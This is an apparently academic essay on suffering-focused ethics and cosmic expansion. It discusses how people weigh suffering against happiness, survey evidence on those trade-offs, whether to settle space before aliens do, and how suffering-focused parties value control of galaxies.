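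In an online discussion, Tomasik accepted that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50, if one weighs pleasure against pain as ordinary people do. A classical utilitarian would favour expansion throughout this range, and someone who gave suffering 60 times the ordinary weight would oppose it throughout. Someone who gave suffering 10 times the ordinary weight would favour expansion only if the factor were above 10.

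Tomasik rejects the ordinary rates as "insane" because they would allow a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. At Tomasik's own rates, the future is almost certain to be negative in expectation.

Gloor sets a higher cut-off, estimating that a view mainly recommends preventing bad outcomes if it treats reducing extreme suffering as about 100 times as important as creating extreme happiness. Gloor also wrote "maybe 1,000" in the essay, and later explained this as a margin of caution. Gloor's number and Tomasik's measure different things, so the higher cut-off doesn't show that Gloor is more optimistic.

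### What counts as one unit

A weight on suffering is meaningful only if we know what it multiplies. Suppose two people agree that an hour of torture is as bad as 100 hours of headache. One measures suffering in headache hours and uses a weight of 2. The other measures it in torture hours, so *b* is 100 times smaller and the weight has to be 200. They agree on the value of every possible galaxy, but the second person sounds far more suffering-focused. Tomasik's range uses the trades that ordinary people accept, whereas Gloor's cut-off compares the best happiness with the worst suffering that advanced technology could produce.

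Energy might provide a neutral unit for comparing happiness and suffering. The reference entry *Hedonium* credits Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* with introducing the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Dolorium is the equivalent for pain. According to Knutsson (2017), Shulman argued that the best possible pleasure hardware would produce as many units of pleasure per joule as the best possible pain hardware would produce units of pain. If so, a civilisation that used 99 joules on hedonium for every joule on dolorium would have a happiness-to-suffering ratio of 99, and people could compare futures by how much energy went to each.

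Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has said what the units are. To compare how much fear or pride a joule could produce, someone would first have to decide how much pride equals a given amount of fear. Counting just-noticeable differences might work for moderate feelings in people, who can report when something changes. But a machine built to produce as many of these differences as possible might strike us as cheating, and we might not think it was suffering especially badly.

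Even if the two kinds of hardware were equally efficient, one might be much easier to build than the other. Equal efficiency also wouldn't mean equal intensity. Hardware that maximises total pleasure might spread it over many mild experiences, so the worst pain could still be more intense than any pleasure. Someone who thinks agony has special moral importance could fully accept Shulman's claim and still reject a galaxy with 99 parts hedonium.

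Shulman also cited animals' choices and the number of neurons involved as evidence. Knutsson replies that you can't count the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain without knowing which amounts are equal. He also asks Shulman to explain how animals' choices support the claim.

Most people would say that the worst pain they can imagine is stronger than the best pleasure, and evolution may explain why. An animal that could give itself unlimited pleasure might stop looking for food, so natural selection may have limited how much pleasure animals can feel. There was less selection pressure to limit pain, because animals are unlikely to inflict it on themselves. If this is why pleasure seems weaker, engineers could remove the limit. Gloor takes this argument seriously but thinks the gap might instead reflect a real difference between happiness and suffering that technology couldn't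 remove.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* gives a minimalist version of the second possibility. If people mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and it makes little sense to call the best pleasure as intense as the worst suffering. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends the opposing view that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. They could then be compared, but the dimension could still extend further in one direction than the other.

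Knutsson's position on energy is the stronger one, because equal efficiency is at most a default guess until someone defines the units. Only people who give happiness no weight can do without a common scale for happiness and suffering, and even they need a way to compare mild pain with severe pain.

### How people weigh suffering against happiness

Even without a natural unit, researchers can ask how people trade particular kinds of happiness and suffering against each other. David Althaus proposes separating two numbers. A person's N-ratio, or normative ratio, is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good things. Their E-ratio is how much more good than bad they expect the future to contain. If happiness is the only good and suffering the only bad, these are *w* and *h*/*b*, and the person should think the future is worth having if their E-ratio is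 higher than their N-ratio, as with an E-ratio of 1,000 and an N-ratio of 100. But most people also care about things such as love, knowledge and injustice, which affect both ratios.

Althaus suggests estimating N-ratios by asking people to imagine a world that contains 100 people in extreme suffering and a utopia of kind and intelligent people, and to say how many people would have to live in the utopia for it to be right to create this world. The answers would depend heavily on the details, so Althaus would ask roughly 30 such questions and check whether people who give high numbers to some also give high numbers to the rest. People might not be this consistent. A single weight could not describe the values of someone who would demand many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, yet accept a week of depression for a single good hour.

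Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all in the United States. In one, 474 people considered a world of 1,000 inhabitants where happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like being tortured. One group said what percentage of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, and the other said what percentage of each life would have to be happy. Both groups gave an average answer of about 75%.

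That could mean that participants give suffering extra weight, or only that they think torture is more intense than falling in love. To separate these explanations, the researchers told another 278 people that the two experiences were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the result neutral. The average fell to just over 60%, or about 1.5 to 1. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%. Many people are therefore close to classical utilitarians on this question, and others who want much more happiness raise the average.

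An earlier pilot study by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman produced far more extreme answers. They asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused. Nobody would accept less than 800 minutes of pleasure, and when the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one said that no number of people would be enough. The answers were probably more extreme partly because participants were asked to imagine harming someone rather than just judging a world.

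The wording of a question affects people's answers even when nobody has to act. In a pilot for the 2022 study, participants said how many times more happy people than unhappy people there would have to be, instead of giving a percentage. The median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 or 4 for the usual question.

Participants also seemed to have trouble accounting for intensity. In another experiment, 356 people used a linear scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable. For a world where some people were at +1 and the rest at −100, they required on average 82% to be at +1. A classical utilitarian who took the scale literally would require more than 99%. When the happy people were at +100 and the unhappy ones at −1, participants still required 62% to be happy, though the utilitarian would require only about 1%. Taken at face value, these averages imply a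 weight on suffering of about 0.05 in the first world and about 160 in the second, so they can't sensibly be used in the break-even formula.

Participants answered differently when asked about adding one person. They thought that adding someone blissful to a world of a million neutral people improved it about as much as adding someone miserable worsened it. The result was the same when the world was empty or had ten billion people in it. Few participants seem to have thought that creating happy people is neutral, although this too depended on wording. In a pilot where pressing a button on a magical machine created the new person, participants judged creating a happy person to be barely better than neutral and creating an unhappy one to be extremely bad.

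The experiment most relevant to cosmic expansion asked 789 people to compare two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times larger than the other. Half the participants were told that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and the other half that everyone was unhappy. The average answers, on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger), were as follows.

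| Sizes compared | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.7 | 2.3 |

As the numbers grew, people lost interest in adding happy lives but became more determined to avoid unhappy ones. At the largest sizes, they slightly preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. This pattern is much closer to the view that puts a ceiling on happiness than to a constant weight. Some participants mentioned overcrowding, even though the instructions ruled it out, so the answers may partly reflect a dislike of crowds. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* nevertheless argues from this asymmetry that ordinary moral views support giving priority to preventing futures with vast numbers of miserable beings.

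*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to people's ratings of their own lives in the World Happiness Report, and finds that the world's total wellbeing becomes negative. The size of that asymmetry changes with the wording of the survey question, so it is weak support for such a large conclusion.

Reinstein summarised two expert reviews of the research for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations, and calls the research a strong start but wants it replicated around the world. One reviewer, Stijn Bruers, suggests asking what percentage of people would have to be unhappy for a world to be bad overall. If the answer is also about 60%, people may weigh happiness and suffering equally and merely hesitate to call a mixed world good or bad. The other reviewer objects to reporting an average as what "people believe", since it may not be anyone's view.

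The surveys suggest that most people's weights are far below 100. If suffering counts three times as much as happiness, the galaxy with 99 parts happiness and one part suffering is worth 96 units. People in communities that discuss suffering a lot can answer very differently. A participant in *AMA*, an online question session with Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering, was puzzled by a Facebook poll of effective altruists in which the most popular answer was that almost no amount of extreme happiness could outweigh a day of drowning in lava.

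### Four futures

Gloor shows how these weights affect priorities by comparing four futures that last equally long.

| Future | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Business as usual | Life on Earth as it is now, with poverty, disease and factory farms, and no known suffering elsewhere |
| Astronomical suffering | A vast population across space, 90% of it in moderate suffering and 10% in strong or unbearable suffering, with little or no happiness |
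| Small paradise | An Earth where everyone is always happy and nobody suffers |
| Astronomical paradise | The same happiness across as many galaxies as possible |

Astronomical suffering is the worst of these outcomes on nearly any view, and almost nobody would call astronomical paradise worse than business as usual. People disagree about how much better or worse each outcome is than the others. On what Gloor calls upside-focused views, astronomical paradise is so much better than the rest that even small paradise is a disappointment. On downside-focused views, the largest gap is between astronomical suffering and everything else. A weakly downside-focused person may still think astronomical paradise is much better than small paradise, as long as that gap is the smaller of the two.

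Now suppose that 1% of the people in astronomical paradise live in constant misery. An upside-focused person would still rank this outcome near the top, but Gloor places it close to business as usual on weakly downside-focused views. In the break-even formula, the happiness and the misery cancel out when misery has a weight of about 99, leaving a total near zero. Business as usual ranks close to this because everything that happens on Earth is also close to zero on a cosmic scale.

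On strongly downside-focused views, Gloor moves the flawed paradise well towards astronomical suffering. Simply adding up the suffering suggests a shorter move, between a hundredth and a tenth of the distance for a strict negative utilitarian, depending on how much the moderate suffering in the worst future counts. The flawed paradise would still contain vastly more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

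The same gaps explain why downside-focused people put little effort into creating utopias. Suppose there is a 10% chance of business as usual, with 1 unit of suffering, and a 10% chance of astronomical suffering, with a million units. Turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while cutting the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 9% would prevent 10,000.

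A commenter on Gloor's essay objected that the term "downside-focused" mixes up moral views with predictions. It could apply to both a strict negative utilitarian and a classical utilitarian who is pessimistic about the future, though they disagree about the value of almost everything. It can also separate weak negative utilitarians from classical utilitarians, who agree far more often.

Gloor replied that the term is meant to include predictions. It sorts views by their practical recommendations, which fall into two rough groups for the long-term future. A classical utilitarian is upside-focused at present, because there seems to be more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. If the future were likely to be terrible and nobody could do much to create happiness, the same person would become downside-focused with the same values. Gloor places absolute, lexical and lexical threshold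 negative utilitarians in the downside-focused group, along with weak negative utilitarians who give suffering enough extra weight.

This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding what to work on, but the commenter is right that a negotiator can't tell from the label what evidence would change someone's mind about expansion. Gloor imagines an optimist and a pessimist who both think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering. If the optimist expects 50 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, a galaxy with one unit of suffering is worth 50 − 10 = 40. If the pessimist expects only 2, it is worth 2 − 10 = −8. They disagree about whether expansion is good, but better evidence about the future could bring them to agree. A strict negative utilitarian wouldn't be persuaded by any forecast of the settlers' happiness, and would need to be convinced that expansion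 won't add to suffering at all.

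## What a suffering-focused party can use resources for

A strict negative utilitarian who thinks every settled galaxy makes the universe worse may still want some stars, possibly a great many, because preventing suffering takes minds, machines and energy. The number depends on the work, since one star may be enough for research, while relief could keep using resources for as long as there is suffering within reach.

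### Research

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) expects negative utilitarians to want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering, but not vast amounts, since they don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. In this respect they resemble egoists who would be content with one immortal copy of themselves and a few backups.

Bostrom's figures for computing power suggest that returns to research on suffering fall off early. By his estimate, one star could power as much computation as 10²⁵ human brains. If that many researchers couldn't work out which systems suffer and how to build ones that don't, a second star probably wouldn't help much.

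The research could also do harm. Tomasik counts laboratory simulations among the ways an advanced civilisation might multiply suffering, and finding out what can suffer may require creating things that suffer. Future people might try extreme suffering in controlled doses to judge how bad it is, though Tomasik hopes they could predict what they would conclude without torturing anyone. A careful party might therefore stop the research even if it could still learn something with more computing power.

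Even a small research programme could prevent an enormous amount of suffering. A discovery that cut suffering by 1% across 20 billion settled galaxies would prevent as much suffering as emptying 200 million of them. The benefit grows as other people settle more galaxies, without requiring any more research. But the settlers would have to adopt the discovery, and someone would have to monitor whether they did.

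### Watching other parties

Nobody far away could notice a broken agreement promptly, because the Virgo Supercluster is about 110 million light years across and a signal from its edge takes 55 million years to reach the centre. Tomasik considers monitoring systems and travelling inspectors, but sees little to stop a galaxy's rulers from destroying the inspectors. A permanent mix of factions in each galaxy might work better, if each faction could keep the others in check.

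Observing has different returns from restraining. Suppose that one star in a million is enough to observe a whole galaxy. Extra stars within that galaxy soon add nothing, but returns across galaxies are constant because each newly settled galaxy needs its own observers. Observing 20 billion galaxies would take 20,000 galaxies' worth of stars, which is only a millionth of the total. Those stars would have to be spread across all the galaxies, since 20,000 whole galaxies in one corner of the universe would be almost useless for this purpose.

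Restraining others could take far more resources than watching them. A force too weak to stop a cruel majority achieves little, and its value jumps once it is strong enough, so returns are convex up to that point. The party needs resources for either purpose only because of what others do, so if nobody else expands, it needs none for watching or restraint.

### Relieving suffering that already exists

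The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for expeditions to relieve suffering on other planets. HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies to critics of Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, suggests using self-reproducing robot probes. Engineers have studied such probes as a way to explore or colonise the galaxy, and the same probes could redesign ecosystems in which animals starve or are eaten alive. Covering a single galaxy might take tens of millions of years. Pearce (2025) presented the idea at a conference at University College London in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*.

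The moral argument is much more ordinary than the engineering. Almost everyone would save a drowning toddler, even though the child might become the grandparent of a future Hitler. HedWeb argues that uncertainty about remote consequences doesn't excuse letting the child drown, and so doesn't excuse ignoring helpless creatures elsewhere.

If such creatures are spread evenly through space, the returns to relief are linear, because the thousandth galaxy contains as much suffering as the first. The returns are zero if there are none, and HedWeb says that ending suffering on Earth would then effectively fulfil our responsibilities. It gives some reasons to expect suffering elsewhere. Early life probably needs carbon and liquid water wherever it arises, and pleasure and pain are an efficient way to steer an animal, so they may have evolved many times. But life may also have required a series of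 very unlikely accidents, and present technology could not detect suffering on a distant planet.

A suffering-focused party that could travel could survey other galaxies for suffering instead of guessing how much there is. Surveying a few thousand would teach it a good deal about the rest, so the returns to further surveying would diminish early, even if it could keep using resources just as well to help those it found.

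Tomasik doubts that rescue would be the main result of space travel. Most alien life may be bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want alien habitats left alone, and other people might not use the energy for a rescue unless they also wanted to mine the planet. Spreading misery is easier, since a capsule of hardy organisms is simpler to build than a probe that can reform an ecosystem. Many more planets may also be able to support life than already do, and settlers could turn almost any planet into a computer that simulates wild animals.

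Tomasik's comparison between wildlife and the computers that could replace it is a strong argument against large-scale settlement as a way to relieve wild animals' suffering. It is a weaker argument against sending a small probe that doesn't use the star's energy. But anyone who can send such probes can also send settlers, and the people who want to relieve suffering may not be the ones who decide which to send.

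There could also be things in need of relief that nobody yet recognises. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* suggests that people might come to care about fundamental physics, or discover that they live in a simulation and can affect what lies outside it. It attributes most of the expected benefit to possibilities that nobody has thought of. It concludes that the benefits of humanity's survival may well exceed the expected harms, even on views focused on disvalue.

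Tomasik thinks there is about a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to believe that ordinary physical processes in significant parts of the universe are dense with suffering. Most discoveries could increase suffering as easily as reduce it, but this one might be an exception, since most people would support re-engineering the processes if they had to give up little. Reducing this suffering would then be an immense task with linear returns to resources. However, a guess about one's own future opinion isn't much evidence that these processes involve suffering, and nobody knows how to reduce it if they do.

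### Settling a region before a crueller civilisation does

Someone who regards human expansion as bad might still prefer it to expansion by aliens. In Tomasik's example, expansion guided by human values is worth −0.5 and expansion by aliens is worth −1. If humans stay at home, aliens settle the region with probability *P*, for an expected value of −*P*. On these numbers, humans should go first if *P* is above 50%.

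That assumes human values would stay in charge. Competition could wear them down over time, or a rogue AI, meaning an artificial intelligence pursuing arbitrary goals, could replace humans altogether. Tomasik gives such uncaring forces a probability *Q* of controlling Earth's expansion and assumes that they would be as bad as the aliens. If *Q* is 0.5, going first has an expected value of

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

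Humans should now go first only if *P* is above 75%. Tomasik thinks 0.5 is probably too low for *Q*, given how often one dominant power has replaced another on Earth.

More generally, if expansion guided by human values causes *c* times as much suffering as alien expansion, *P* has to exceed *Q* + (1 − *Q*)*c*. The table shows the threshold for several values.

| Suffering under human values (*c*) | *Q* = 0 | *Q* = 0.5 | *Q* = 0.8 |
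|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 1.2 | Never | Never | Never |

Even if human values would cause no suffering at all, an even chance of losing control keeps the threshold at 50%.

Tomasik also considers what happens if a rogue AI is better or worse than the aliens, and if the aliens are as likely as humans to lose control to one. Let *H* be the value of expansion by a rogue AI, and keep *Q* at 0.5. The threshold is then

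*P* > (*H* − 0.5) / (*H* − 1)

If *H* is −1, the threshold is again 75%. It falls to 50% if a rogue AI would cause no suffering, and rises to about 95% if a rogue AI would be ten times as bad as the aliens. In that last case, the danger from rogue AI is so great on both sides that it hardly matters whether humans are kinder than aliens.

It isn't obvious that they are kinder. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation, partly because of parental instincts and trade, and partly because people tend to agree with the morals they grew up with. But human settlers would tend to create minds like their own, so more of what happened in those minds would count as suffering by human standards, which could push *c* above 1.

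*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* makes a similar appeal to shared values. What people would want after careful reflection probably depends on human culture and the human brain, so a human civilisation should suit them better than an alien one. Someone who expects human expansion to be bad should therefore expect alien expansion to be worse, and become considerably less pessimistic about human survival. This argument is weakest for people with suffering-focused views, whom it is meant to reassure, because they disagree with most other humans about whether to fill space with life. An alien civilisation with no such ambition might suit them better.

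### Whether anyone else is coming

Estimates of *P* differ enormously. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* deals with "grabby" civilisations, which spread at close to the speed of light and visibly change whatever they take over. Nobody has seen one, and what we can infer from that depends on which anthropic theory we use, meaning which rule for reasoning from the fact of one's own existence.

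The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers are in one's position. Under this assumption, the model makes it almost certain that the affectable universe will contain many grabby civilisations. The self-sampling assumption has people reason as if they were a random member of some group, in this case all observers in intelligent civilisations. Under that assumption, the model gives a probability of about 85% that the affectable universe will contain none. That conclusion reverses if one is certain that planets around stars that outlive the Sun can support advanced life. *P* could therefore be far above or far below 75%, depending on a philosophical dispute that astronomical observations cannot settle.

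Even if aliens are coming, they might arrive too late to take everything that humans would have taken, so what matters is the expected share they would take. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates this share at 84%, with a conservative estimate of 64%. Tomasik's threshold lies between the two. Both figures assume that people should treat their own choices as evidence about the choices of their exact copies elsewhere in a vast universe, and should give weight to what those copies achieve. The claim in the title is mostly wrong for someone who counts only what their own act causes.

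Anyone who accepts the 84% faces two further complications. The same essay mentions a companion hypothesis that alien civilisations produce about as much value as human ones. If they also produce about as much suffering, *c* is close to 1 and the threshold is close to 100%. And if choices on Earth are evidence about choices elsewhere, deciding to stay at home makes it slightly more likely that aliens do too, though Tomasik expects this effect to be weak.

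Where settling space first is worthwhile, the returns are roughly linear until the settlers meet other civilisations. In one crowded scenario from the Center on Long-Term Risk, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe. One from Earth would end up with around 0.1% of the affectable universe, which would still include at least 100,000 galaxies. But the region humans could keep from aliens gets smaller as it becomes more certain that aliens are coming.

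### Harm done and harm left alone

Gloor distinguishes s-risks by action, which human activity causes, from s-risks by omission, in which humans fail to prevent suffering that would occur even without them. Rescue missions and pre-emptive settlement both address omissions. Gloor thinks that risks by action are more plausible, partly because the observable universe looks empty. Humanity could also prevent suffering of the second kind only if compassionate values kept firm control of its expansion, which is arguably unlikely, whereas carelessness is enough to cause harm by action. Gloor concludes that people with downside-focused views have more to lose than to gain from expansion.

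Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of suffering within reach and a 30% chance that compassionate people control the expansion. The chance of a successful rescue is then at most 6%, against a 70% chance of careless expansion. Even if the compassionate settlers caused no suffering themselves, a rescue would have to relieve nearly 12 times as much suffering as careless expansion would add for expansion to break even on average. Helping alien wildlife could hardly relieve that much if computers can hold far more suffering than animals can. Relieving suffering in fundamental physics might, but only if the most speculative idea in this discussion is true.

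Gloor's appeal to an empty universe is less persuasive against pre-emptive settlement. A quiet sky is some evidence that aliens are rare, but fast-moving ones would be hard to see before they arrived. A civilisation that started spreading a billion years ago from two billion light years away would still be invisible from Earth. In the crowded scenario, grabby civilisations already hold about 22% of the observable universe, and the median wait before anyone on Earth could see one is around 1.5 billion years.

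## Where such a party fits among values sorted by their returns to resources

A party that wants a few stars for research, and perhaps a great many for restraining others, is hard to place beside total utilitarians who want every galaxy and a majority who are content with one galaxy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, the companion to the essay that proposes the Milky Way bargain, gives the fullest classification of moral views by their returns to resources. Some suffering-focused views fit this classification well, but strict negative utilitarianism fits less easily.

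### Linear and bounded views

The essay is about how hard it would be to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible. Its scale gives human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Other futures are valued by comparing them with gambles between these two. If someone thinks a certain future is exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction, it has a value of 0.8. Forethought calls any future above 0.5 "mostly great". A view is "easygoing" if mostly great futures are fairly likely even when nobody seriously tries to bring about the best one, and "fussy" if they are very unlikely.

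This method works only for views that can compare every pair of gambles and that satisfy continuity, an assumption that believers in thresholds reject. The classification therefore excludes lexical and lexical threshold negative utilitarians, as well as anyone who thinks a filled galaxy and an empty one are on a par. Forethought leaves these views aside without calling them unreasonable.

The remaining views divide mainly into unbounded ones, which set no limit on how good a world could be, and bounded ones, which do. Unbounded views can be linear, concave or convex (Forethought calls the last two "sublinear" and "superlinear"). Forethought sets the convex ones aside. It also drops the concave ones, because they have almost all the problems of bounded views and are still open to the charge of fanaticism, meaning that a tiny chance of something vast enough can outweigh any guaranteed good.

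That leaves linear views, which are fussy for two reasons. On these views, a mostly great future would have to use most of the reachable galaxies, and use them in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than nearly all others. Weak negative utilitarians who give suffering a constant weight hold linear views.

A bounded view is linear in practice if its limit applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large, and so full of other civilisations, that humanity could change its total value only slightly, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is almost straight. Returns visibly level off only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia around a single star is already mostly great holds such a view.

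### How one bad star can spoil a universe

Such a person still has to decide how to combine goods with bads. They can aggregate them jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and applying the limit to the result. Or they can aggregate them separately, by applying one curve to all the goods and another to all the bads, then subtracting the second result from the first.

Suppose that *x* star systems of common-sense utopia are worth *x* / (*x* + 1), so the first system gets halfway to the limit. Suppose also that one bad system exactly cancels out one good system. The table gives rounded values for four futures. In the third column, the badness of bad systems levels off just as the goodness of good ones does, and in the fourth it grows linearly with their number.

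| Future | Joint | Separate, badness levels off | Separate, badness linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² good systems | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² good systems, 1 bad | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10²² good systems, 1,000 bad | 1 | 0.001 | −999 |

Suppose goods and bads count separately, and a single bad star system takes the total halfway to the lower limit. Then one bad system among the 10²² stars within reach is enough to keep the future from being mostly great. Forethought puts the world's present wealth at $400 trillion, and one part in 10²² of that is about four millionths of a cent.

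Joint aggregation avoids this but has its own strange consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them out, its value would be zero. Adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would raise that to 0.5, the same as if the utopia were all there was. Forethought thinks such a small change could not take a future from no better than extinction to halfway to the best. It concludes that the least implausible bounded views aggregate goods and bads separately and put no meaningful limit on how bad things can get, as in the last column.

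The last column has the same structure as Knutsson's version of negative utilitarianism, in which the value of happiness has a ceiling. But a person could hold such values without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. They need only believe that there is a limit to how good a future can get, that it can always get worse, and that a good place doesn't cancel out a bad one. Because their values are satiable only with respect to good things, in a civilisation of 10²² stars they would have almost nothing to gain from more good systems and a great deal to gain from removing bad ones.

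### A scale with no length

For strict negative utilitarians, nothing is better than a universe without suffering. If extinction would leave such a universe, it is as good as the best feasible future, even though the scale sets them at 0 and 1. Gambles between the two also can't be used to value a future with some suffering, because that future is worse than both and so worse than every mixture of them.

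The problem doesn't arise if extinction would leave suffering behind. Forethought defines extinction as the end of humanity without a morally valuable successor, which could leave wild animals on Earth. Suppose these animals would go on to suffer 10 units, and that in the best feasible future people would relieve all of it. Extinction and the best feasible future would then differ in value, but only by 10 units. On this scale, a future with a million units of suffering would have a value of (10 − 1,000,000) / 10, or −99,999.

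A strict negative utilitarian could also set 0 and 1 at any two other outcomes that are not equally good, but this changes how demanding the view appears. If the worst feasible future is 0 and a universe without suffering is 1, a future with a thousandth as much suffering as the worst one scores 0.999. By that measure strict negative utilitarians are among the most easygoing people, although on Forethought's scale only the complete absence of added suffering would satisfy them. The labels "easygoing" and "fussy" are therefore not very informative about this view.

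Forethought brings up strict negative utilitarianism when discussing how someone unsure which moral theory is right could compare the stakes under each. It starts from a view on which badness is linear and goodness has an upper bound. As the bound is lowered further and further, the view approaches strict negative utilitarianism. The next table applies this to a future with as much happiness as the bound allows and 10 units of suffering, assuming extinction would leave none.

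| Upper bound on goodness | Total value | Value with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −9.9 | −99 |
| 0 | −10 | Undefined |

The total approaches −10 smoothly, and only the rescaled value diverges. Forethought suggests that utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians plausibly agree about how bad suffering is and disagree only about the value of good things. Suffering would then be a better common unit for comparing the two theories than the difference in value between extinction and the best future, which may be zero under strict negative utilitarianism.

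### Use, control and others' use

Tomasik sorts the parties to a future compromise by their attitude to risk. Risk-neutral parties, such as those that want as many flourishing minds or paperclips as possible, have linear returns. Risk-averse parties need only a small share, so a compromise acts as insurance for them. An egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself may have almost no chance of winning control of the future, but a good chance of getting her copy under a compromise. Tomasik puts negative utilitarians in the risk-averse group too, because their research needs are modest.

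This is hard to reconcile with the last column of the first table, where someone with 10²² wonderful star systems is so hard to satisfy that they regard the whole future as a disaster because of 1,000 bad ones. The conflict comes from treating "resources" as one thing, when a party may value three different things: its own use of resources (use), its power to decide what happens to them (control), and other parties' use of theirs (others' use).

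Suppose there are 100 galaxies. A suffering-focused party holds 5 and leaves them empty. An expansionist settles the other 95, gaining 1 unit of value from each and causing 1 unit of suffering in each. If the suffering-focused party is strictly negative utilitarian, it values this outcome at −95. Settling its own 5 galaxies, even without causing any suffering, would leave the total unchanged, so its return to using them is zero. But each additional galaxy it kept empty would avert 1 unit of suffering. With 6 galaxies the total would be −94, with 50 it would be −50, and the hundredth galaxy would add as much as the sixth. Its demand for control is therefore linear and would not be satiated until it held all 100.

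The suffering-focused party wants control of galaxies only because it objects to how others would use them. If the expansionist learned to settle a galaxy with 0.1 units of suffering instead of 1, the total would improve from −95 to −9.5 even if no galaxy changed owner, and the suffering-focused party would have a tenth as much reason to want each one.

Tomasik is therefore right about the use of resources, leaving aside large undertakings such as rescue missions, but the comparison with insurance doesn't apply. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent between certain suffering in 50 galaxies and a coin toss between suffering in 100 and in none, just as a total utilitarian would be if the stakes were happiness. The egoist, by contrast, would give up a lot for certainty.

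The linear demand for control also assumes that someone else would otherwise settle each galaxy. Holding a galaxy that would have stayed empty averts nothing, and holding one with a one-in-four chance of being settled averts a quarter of a unit in expectation. The benefit of holding a galaxy also depends on whether the expansionist can go elsewhere. If it has ships for only 60 of the 100 galaxies, the suffering-focused party could hold 40 without preventing any settlement, because the ships would fill the other 60. Each galaxy it held beyond those 40 would avert one unit.

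That changes which gambles the party should accept. A guaranteed 40 galaxies gives an outcome of −60, the same as having none. A coin toss between 80 galaxies and none gives either −20 or −60, which averages −40, so the party should prefer the coin toss. A party whose views about suffering are linear can therefore have convex returns to control because of what its rival can do.

Climate policy has a similar difficulty. When a coalition of countries cuts its emissions, pollution elsewhere tends to increase, which economists call carbon leakage (Kellogg School of Management, 2012). In *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, the economist Bård Harstad (2012) argues that the coalition should buy foreign deposits of fossil fuel and leave them in the ground. The cheapest deposits to buy are the ones that are barely worth exploiting. Similarly, a party that acquired galaxies to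 keep them unused, choosing those that others would give up for little, would want to be sure that someone had been planning to settle them.

### Wanting a thing one has no use for

A negative externality is a harm that one party's activity imposes on others, such as pollution. Tomasik compares computations that contain suffering to pollution. The comparison explains how someone can care a great deal about who owns a thing without wanting to use it.

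Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, built a formal model of this situation. Each potential buyer would gain a certain amount from owning the object and lose a separate amount if a particular rival got it. When the losses are much larger than the gains, the seller does best by keeping the object and collecting payments from those who would otherwise be harmed. Their main example is Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no direct interest in these old-fashioned weapons but feared that they would spread to other countries. In 1994 Ukraine received $350 million from the United States towards dismantling nuclear weapons and another $350 million in economic aid.

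A strict negative utilitarian values a galaxy at zero and loses 1 unit if the expansionist gets it. The size of that loss depends on the rival. If another expansionist would cause only 0.2 units of suffering per galaxy, the suffering-focused party prefers that one by 0.8 units, though it wants neither to have the galaxy. Jehiel and colleagues also assume that nobody can avoid the harm by refusing to take part, since buyers cannot "escape to the moon". That assumption applies even more strongly to a party that minds suffering wherever it happens.

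The comparison with pollution doesn't hold for compensation. A factory can pay its neighbours enough to make up for the smoke, because they care about things besides clean air. A strict negative utilitarian cares only about suffering, so suffering in one galaxy could be made up for only by less suffering in another.

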